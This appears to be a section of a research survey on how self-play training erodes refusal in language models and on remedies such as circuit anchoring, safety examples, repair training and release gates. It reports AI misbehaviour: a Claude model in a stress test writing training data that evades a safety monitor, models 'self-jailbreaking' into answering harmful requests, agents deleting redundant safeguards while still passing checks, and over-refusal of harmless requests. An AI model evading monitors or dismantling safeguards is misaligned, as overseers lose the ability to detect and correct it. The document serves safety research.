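|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (%) | 98.0 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 24.8 |

The refusal rate falls by little more than one point in the first round and by more than twelve in the eighth, although the training pressure is the same in every round. To someone watching the refusal rate, this would look very much like a tipping point. It raises much the same practical worry, since a small loss in the first few rounds doesn't guarantee a small loss in later ones.

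### Whether a closed system must become less safe

The theorem in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, which is meant to show that a closed self-improving system must become less safe, gets its decline from an assumption. When a kind of safe text *A*, and anything similar, is missing from a round's training data, Wang and colleagues assume that its expected probability obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)] \le (1-\eta)\,P_t(A) + r_N$$

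where η is the fraction lost and *r*_N is a small error term. If the text stays missing for *t* rounds, repeating this step gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P_t(A)] \le (1-\eta)^t P_0(A) + \frac{r_N}{\eta}$$

If the error term *r*_N is zero, the upper limit follows the steady-loss curve. Otherwise it never falls below *r*_N/η, which is 2% if, for example, η is 5% and *r*_N is 0.1%. The theorem concerns text that is already much rarer than that, with a probability of around one in 10,000 if each round uses 10,000 samples, so a 2% limit doesn't require it to become any rarer. The assumption would force a decline only if the error term were extremely small, and the paper doesn't establish that it is.

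The theorem also assumes that agents learn by imitating their own samples. Absolute Zero meets the isolation condition, since Python's outputs contain no information about which requests a model should refuse. But it learns from rewards, as does Dr. Zero, the system in Wang and colleagues' 20-round experiment. That experiment measures a decline in one system but does not test the theorem's update rule. The paper's other examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined harmful or absurd discussions. These examples illustrate how agents were influenced by what others had already written, but Wang and colleagues did not measure changes in the agents' weights.

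### Comparing each round with the last

A developer might test the model after every round and reject any update that lowers refusal by more than 5 points. In the steady-loss example, every round would pass, because the largest fall is 4.9 points, in round one. The falls shrink to 3.1 points by round ten, but together they total 39.3 points.

Testing each round's fall for statistical significance wouldn't help much. With 200 independent requests per test, only the first round's fall would exceed two standard errors. The tenth round's fall would be about 0.6 standard errors, which is easily mistaken for noise, but the total fall from the original model to the tenth would be nearly 11 standard errors.

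The same problem would arise with the measured losses. In the Gemma comparison, 14.1 points were lost after step 500, an average of 1.6 points per 500 steps, which is about half the standard error for two tests of 520 requests each. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to 97%, an average of about half a point per update.

Real tests are often noisier than this calculation assumes. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a refusal test with 50 requests, each sampled four times. Running the test three times on the same saved models from majority-vote self-training gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. The second result was statistically significant, but the other two runs did not reproduce it. A developer who relies on one run could raise a false alarm or miss a real loss.

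The KL penalty has the same blind spot when its reference model changes every round, as in the self-play loop that Wang and colleagues use in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. A simple case shows how much it can miss. For two normal distributions with the same spread σ and means a distance *d* apart, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When only the mean of a normal distribution moves, its divergence from the original grows with the square of the distance. Ten equal moves in the same direction therefore produce 100 times the divergence that the penalty measures in any single round. Small changes to a language model behave in roughly this way.

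*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improvement, measures drift from the initial model. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, add that detecting cumulative harm requires testing the intermediate models as well as the last update. Those tests would show whether the refusal rate had levelled off or was still falling. If the original model's results are saved, comparing each new model with the original takes no more testing than comparing it with the previous one.

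## Whether refusal can be kept without giving up the gains

A developer can detect a drop in refusal by comparing each new model with the original, but comparing them doesn't prevent the drop. Researchers have proposed remedies at every stage of training, from filtering the problems to rejecting an updated model that fails a safety test. A developer could preserve refusal by skipping self-play training, so a useful remedy also has to keep most of the gain in ability.

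### Screening the problems

Self-play systems filter their training data by checking whether each problem is valid. A developer could add a second filter to discard harmful problems and answers, but it would remove almost nothing in Absolute Zero. Shao and colleagues found nothing overtly harmful in the data the 7B coding model generated for itself, yet the model became less safe.

Shao and colleagues also used the correctly solved problems from self-play for supervised fine-tuning of the original model. Although every answer was right, the safe rate on HarmBench fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. They suggest that optimisation pressure may be a root cause of the loss, but the comparison doesn't isolate pressure, since both methods optimise the model. The result also fits the earlier finding that models forget more when they imitate a fixed set of answers than when they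 learn from fresh ones. Under either explanation, the damage depended on how the model was trained on the data, which a filter that checks only the data can't detect.

A filter can also miss data that does harm. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) had a Claude model write training data meant to pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model, and after enough attempts it succeeded. The monitor is only one of the company's defences. The result also doesn't show that self-play would produce such data by accident, because Claude wrote the data for that purpose and could practise against the monitor.

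A proposer normally has no incentive to get past a safety filter, but a developer could create one by mistake. Absolute Zero gives its proposer a reward of −1 for an invalid task. If a task flagged as harmful also received −1, training would favour whatever the filter accepts, including harmful tasks that it fails to recognise. Discarding flagged tasks without changing the proposer's reward would create a weaker incentive to get past the filter.

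### Rewarding safe replies

A developer can instead add a safety score to the training objective:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{safe}}(x,y)\right]$$

Here *J*_task is the usual self-play objective, *R*_safe is a separate model's score for the safety of reply *y* to prompt *x*, and λ is the weight given to safety. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu and colleagues tried this with Beaver-Cost, an existing model that scores harmfulness. Refusal fell less than in unconstrained training, but ability also rose less. They show both effects only in a chart, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

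The result probably depends on which prompts the safety model scores, and the paper doesn't specify them. Nearly every answer to a mathematics problem is harmless, so scoring only those answers would do little to protect refusal. Scoring replies to harmful requests would give the model being trained practice at refusing, much as attacker-defender training does.

Choosing λ is also difficult. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, sets separate limits on the rates of harmful replies and refusals. Each limit has its own penalty weight, which rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it. Under ordinary GRPO, however, raising the weight on harm may have no effect.

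Suppose a model answers a harmful request four times, and one answer is harmful. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, and GRPO gives each safe answer an advantage of +0.58 and the harmful one −1.73. With a penalty of 10, the mean and standard deviation are both ten times as large, so the advantages are the same. In the experiment, the penalty weight rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the harm rate on held-out tests was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO.

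The automatic weights also depend on the safety scorer being right on average. One scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the penalty for refusing kept rising even though a judge put over-refusal at 2%. Harm fell only slightly, to 7.6%. *Safety as a Budget* reports that a modified version of GRPO fixes both problems, though its experiments don't involve self-play.

### Anchoring the features behind refusal

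Liu and colleagues' own method, Circuit-Anchored Evolution, finds the activity inside the model that produces refusals. It then penalises changes to that activity during training, rather than scoring replies.

#### Finding the circuit

Inside each layer of a language model, a block of artificial neurons produces a list of numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. A transcoder is a small network that translates this activity into a much longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero for any given input. Each entry is called a feature. Ideally, a feature is active only for one recognisable thing, such as a mention of weapons. The transcoder has an encoder *E*, which produces the features, and a decoder *D*, which approximately recovers the original activity *h*:

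$$f = E(h), \qquad h \approx D(f)$$

Liu and colleagues then estimate how much each feature contributes to a refusal. The attribution score of feature *k* is

$$\alpha_k = f_k \cdot \frac{\partial \log \pi(\text{refusal} \mid x)}{\partial f_k}$$

Suppose a feature has an activity of 2, and each extra unit would raise the log-probability of refusing by 0.3. Its score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. As a rough estimate, switching the feature off would multiply the probability of refusing by *e*^−0.6, or about 0.55.

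The *safety circuit* is the set of features whose average score on harmful prompts exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues found a circuit for each of three datasets, using 1,429 prompts in total, and kept only the features that appeared in all three so that the result wouldn't depend on one dataset's wording. The final circuit contained 1.2% to 1.8% of the features, depending on the model.

Switching off the circuit cut the Llama model's refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests from 96.2% to 48.7%, and raising the circuit's activity to ten times its normal level increased the rate to 99.4%. These requests had not been used to find the circuit. Changing the same number of random features moved refusal by no more than about 8 points, with no consistent trend. The circuit clearly matters, but the model still refused almost half the requests without it, so other parts of the model must also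 produce refusals.

#### Holding it in place

Before self-play begins, the system records the circuit's activity in the original model on a set of reference prompts. At each training step:

1. The algorithm computes the usual update for solving or proposing problems.
2. The system runs the current model on 64 reference prompts and measures the circuit's activity through the same transcoders, which stay fixed.
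3. It calculates a penalty for the difference from the original activity and adjusts the update to reduce that penalty.

The paper defines the penalty as a KL divergence. Because a feature's activity is a single number, it first has to be turned into a probability distribution. One version in the paper treats it as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k \in S} \frac{\big(f_k(x;\theta) - f_k(x;\theta_0)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

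where *S* is the circuit, θ₀ the original weights and θ the current ones. If σ is 1 and a feature's activity falls from 2 to 1.5, the penalty is 0.125. If it falls to zero, the penalty is 2. The model can therefore make small adjustments cheaply, but switching a feature off costs 16 times as much.

This penalty has two advantages over the usual alternatives. It always compares the model with the original, not the previous round's version. It also enters the update separately from the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation doesn't cancel its weight.

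#### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor penalty is at most ε after training, the average probability of refusing a harmful request has changed by at most

$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the circuit and the model. The theorem doesn't show that training will keep ε small. Nor does the paper calculate *C*, and without it the limit could be too loose to help. If *C* were 5, for example, a penalty of 0.01 would allow refusal to change by 50 percentage points.

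The proof also assumes that the probability of refusing depends almost entirely on the circuit. Liu and colleagues call this an empirical finding rather than a premise of the theorem, but one step of the proof depends on it. The Llama model still refused 48.7% of the time with the circuit off, which is evidence against the assumption. Even if the circuit's activity stays the same, training could change how later parts of the model respond to it. Cao and colleagues similarly found that, after ordinary fine-tuning, models still recognised harmful requests internally but no longer refused them.

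Another gap is that the theorem assumes a small penalty on the reference prompts, but its conclusion is about harmful requests. This works only if the reference prompts represent harmful requests well, and the paper doesn't specify what they contain. If they were mathematics problems, the anchor would have the same weakness as a KL penalty computed on mathematics problems.

#### Results and costs

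In the main experiments, refusal stayed above 95% for all three small models, with both EVOL-RL and Absolute Zero. Liu and colleagues report that ability rose about as much as it did without the anchor. They give exact scores for two further runs, in per cent:

| Run | Refusal, no anchor | Refusal, anchored | Ability, no anchor | Ability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, 500 steps | 69.85 | 98.47 | 64.72 | 64.58 |
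| Gemma-2-2B-IT, 5,000 steps | 61.24 | 95.81 | 45.82 | 45.37 |

If these figures are right, anchoring prevents nearly all the loss of refusal and lowers ability by less than half a point. The 69.85% comparison figure may be a copying error, but the anchored 9B model's refusal rate is high either way. The results don't include the models' ability before training, so they don't show what share of the gain the anchored models kept.

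The ability scores also leave out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty weight for the Llama model, higher weights sharply increased over-refusal. They chose a weight of 0.8, which kept it "below 18%" on 1,000 ordinary instructions. A model near that limit would refuse more than one harmless request in six, which most users would consider a serious fault.

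The paper is inconsistent about the weight used in its main experiments, so it is unclear whether those results also come with over-refusal. The description of the experiments gives 0.1, but the later discussion gives 0.8. In the Llama experiment, refusal reached only about 90% at a weight of 0.5, so a weight of 0.1 would probably not keep it above 95%. The main results therefore make more sense if the weight was 0.8, in which case they include the over-refusal.

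All this evidence appears to come from the team that proposed the method. Anyone repeating the work would have to settle how to compute the penalty, because the paper's appendix gives conflicting formulas for its gradient. The method needs a model that already refuses harmful requests and has trained transcoders, which rules out many models. AdvBench's requests are undisguised, so the results don't show whether anchored models resist harder attacks.

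### Mixing in examples of careful refusal

A less demanding approach is to include some safety examples in the training data. Yong and Bach tried this against self-jailbreaking, in which a model reasons its way to an excuse for answering a harmful request. They took examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which a model identifies the kind of harm a request involves, recalls the relevant policy and reasons about whether to answer.

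They added just 50 of these to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples behind s1.1-7B, then repeated the training from the original Qwen model. They did the same with a Llama model. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen, no safety examples | Qwen, 50 examples | Llama, no safety examples | Llama, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
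| StrongREJECT, with the start of the reply supplied | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The Qwen model did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. The 50 examples had a large effect for so small a set, although about a fifth to a quarter of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks still worked. More examples of the same kind helped little. Training on the full STAR-1 set lowered the share of WildJailbreak attacks that worked on the Llama model only to 21.4%. A more elaborate method called RECAP reached 11.3%. Yong and Bach suggest that the training data needs to include disguised attacks as well as plain harmful requests.

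After retraining on the examples, the Qwen model still made excuses in the reasoning of about 37% of its safe replies, but it refused anyway. Measurements of its internal activity showed that it had become less inclined to comply in general. This change could also make it refuse harmless requests, and the paper reports no over-refusal test for the retrained models.

Yong and Bach used supervised fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well the remedy would work in self-play. Their 50 examples made up nearly 5% of the training data. Absolute Zero's proposer writes about 96,000 responses over 500 steps, so 50 examples shown once would have far less influence. A developer could repeat them throughout the run, or turn them into harmful requests and reward the model for refusing. Either change would add a small amount of outside data to a system designed to need none.

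### Repairing the finished model

A developer can also let refusal fall and restore it afterwards. Shao and colleagues did this with the 7B base model trained with Absolute Zero, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 1,000 pairs of replies from an existing safety dataset. In DPO, each pair answers the same prompt, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one.

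After the repair, the safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. This recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 points lost, or 13 more safe replies out of 400. If the two sets of replies are treated as separate samples, the gain is about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the repair worked at all. Shao and colleagues report no coding or mathematics scores for the repaired model, so it is unclear whether it kept what it had learned from self-play.

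Training started from a base model that already gave many harmful replies. Repairing an instruction-tuned model that had lost 25 points of refusal would be a more useful test. That repair might be easier, because the model may still have much of what produces refusals, as did the fine-tuned models that still recognised harm.

Larger repair efforts have done better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved general ability. But according to Anthropic's summary, the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

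That is the important case for a model that returns to self-play after its repair. Suppose each round of self-play removes 5 points of safety and each repair recovers 72% of the loss, as Shao and colleagues' figures suggest. The net loss would be 1.4 points a round, or 14 points after ten rounds. Repairing only the final model would avoid safety training in every round, but that single repair would have to reverse the whole accumulated loss.

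### Testing an update before keeping it

The remaining remedy is for the developer to test each updated model and, if it fails, return to the last saved model that passed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* includes this in a checklist for self-evolving agents, along with permanent records of every change and a rollback procedure tested in advance. The paper describes such safeguards as necessary but not sufficient, and does not test them. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also recommends checks before each update, and argues that any change to the weights invalidates earlier safety results.

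Restoring a saved copy of a model is easy, but it undoes everything the model has learned since. According to the survey, a bad prompt is simple to revert, but a fault absorbed into the weights is hard to trace. A developer therefore can't easily remove the harmful part of an update and keep the rest.

If a model refuses nearly everything, the test can detect a small drop in refusal. With 520 independent requests, a fall from 98% to 95% is about 2.6 standard errors. The bigger problem is what to do when an update fails. Suppose each round removes 5% of the remaining refusals, as in the steady-loss example, and the developer requires a refusal rate of at least 90%. Starting from 98%, the first update passes at 93.1% and the second fails at 88.4%. If every attempt at the second round lowers refusal by the same amount, training has to stop there, because testing can select a safe update only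 if the training method sometimes produces one.

Random variation between runs may occasionally produce a safer update, so a developer could train again with a different seed. But each retry also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass the safety test by luck. If each of 20 unsafe candidates had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64%. Testing the successful candidate again on new requests would catch many of these mistakes.

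#### Limits on any test

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies what happens when a system keeps proposing updates forever. Let δ_n be the chance that the test accepts an unsafe update at step *n*, and TPR_n the chance that it accepts a safe one. Safe self-improvement then requires

$$\sum_n \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty$$

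The first condition limits the total risk, and the second means that the system never stops accepting improvements. A test with a constant 1% error rate fails the first condition, because the errors add up without limit. If the error rate instead fell with the square of the step number, from 1% to 0.25% to 0.11% and so on, the total would be about 1.6%. But keeping errors that low would require ever stricter tests, which would tend to reject more good updates too.

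These conditions matter less for a short run. Even if all 20 proposed updates were unsafe, a test with a 1% error rate would have an 18% chance of accepting at least one. That is too high, but a developer could reduce it with a larger test.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no automatic procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, if it has to work for all possible programs. The proof uses programs that refer to themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often a refusal test would misjudge an ordinary language model.

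#### What developers have tried

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working system in which an update must pass automatic checks. The part that proposes changes can't edit the acceptance rules, and the system measures success by verified correct answers rather than the model's own confidence. A small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%, which shows that such checks needn't prevent improvement. But the accepted change was a new strategy proposed by the model, and the checks tested it for correctness, so the experiment doesn't show whether checks can preserve refusal while self-play changes the weights.

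A system may also pass a safety test after losing some of its protection. *Masked Erosion* (2026) examines agents that edit their own instructions and code. If two safeguards block the same harmful action, an agent can delete one and still pass the test that decides whether its edits are kept. The loss may show only when a different model replaces the current one and the remaining safeguard stops working. Something similar could happen in a model's weights if several internal mechanisms support refusal. Testing with harder attacks would help reveal such a loss, because they would get through sooner than plain requests.

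The test also has to be updated as the model changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, cites a case in which 91% of the later attempts that a saved verifier passed had actually failed. The review also notes that rollback restores only the state of the computer. That covers nearly everything for a model that solves Python puzzles in isolation. But an agent that practises on real websites may already have sent a message or deleted a file, and restoring its old weights won't undo that.
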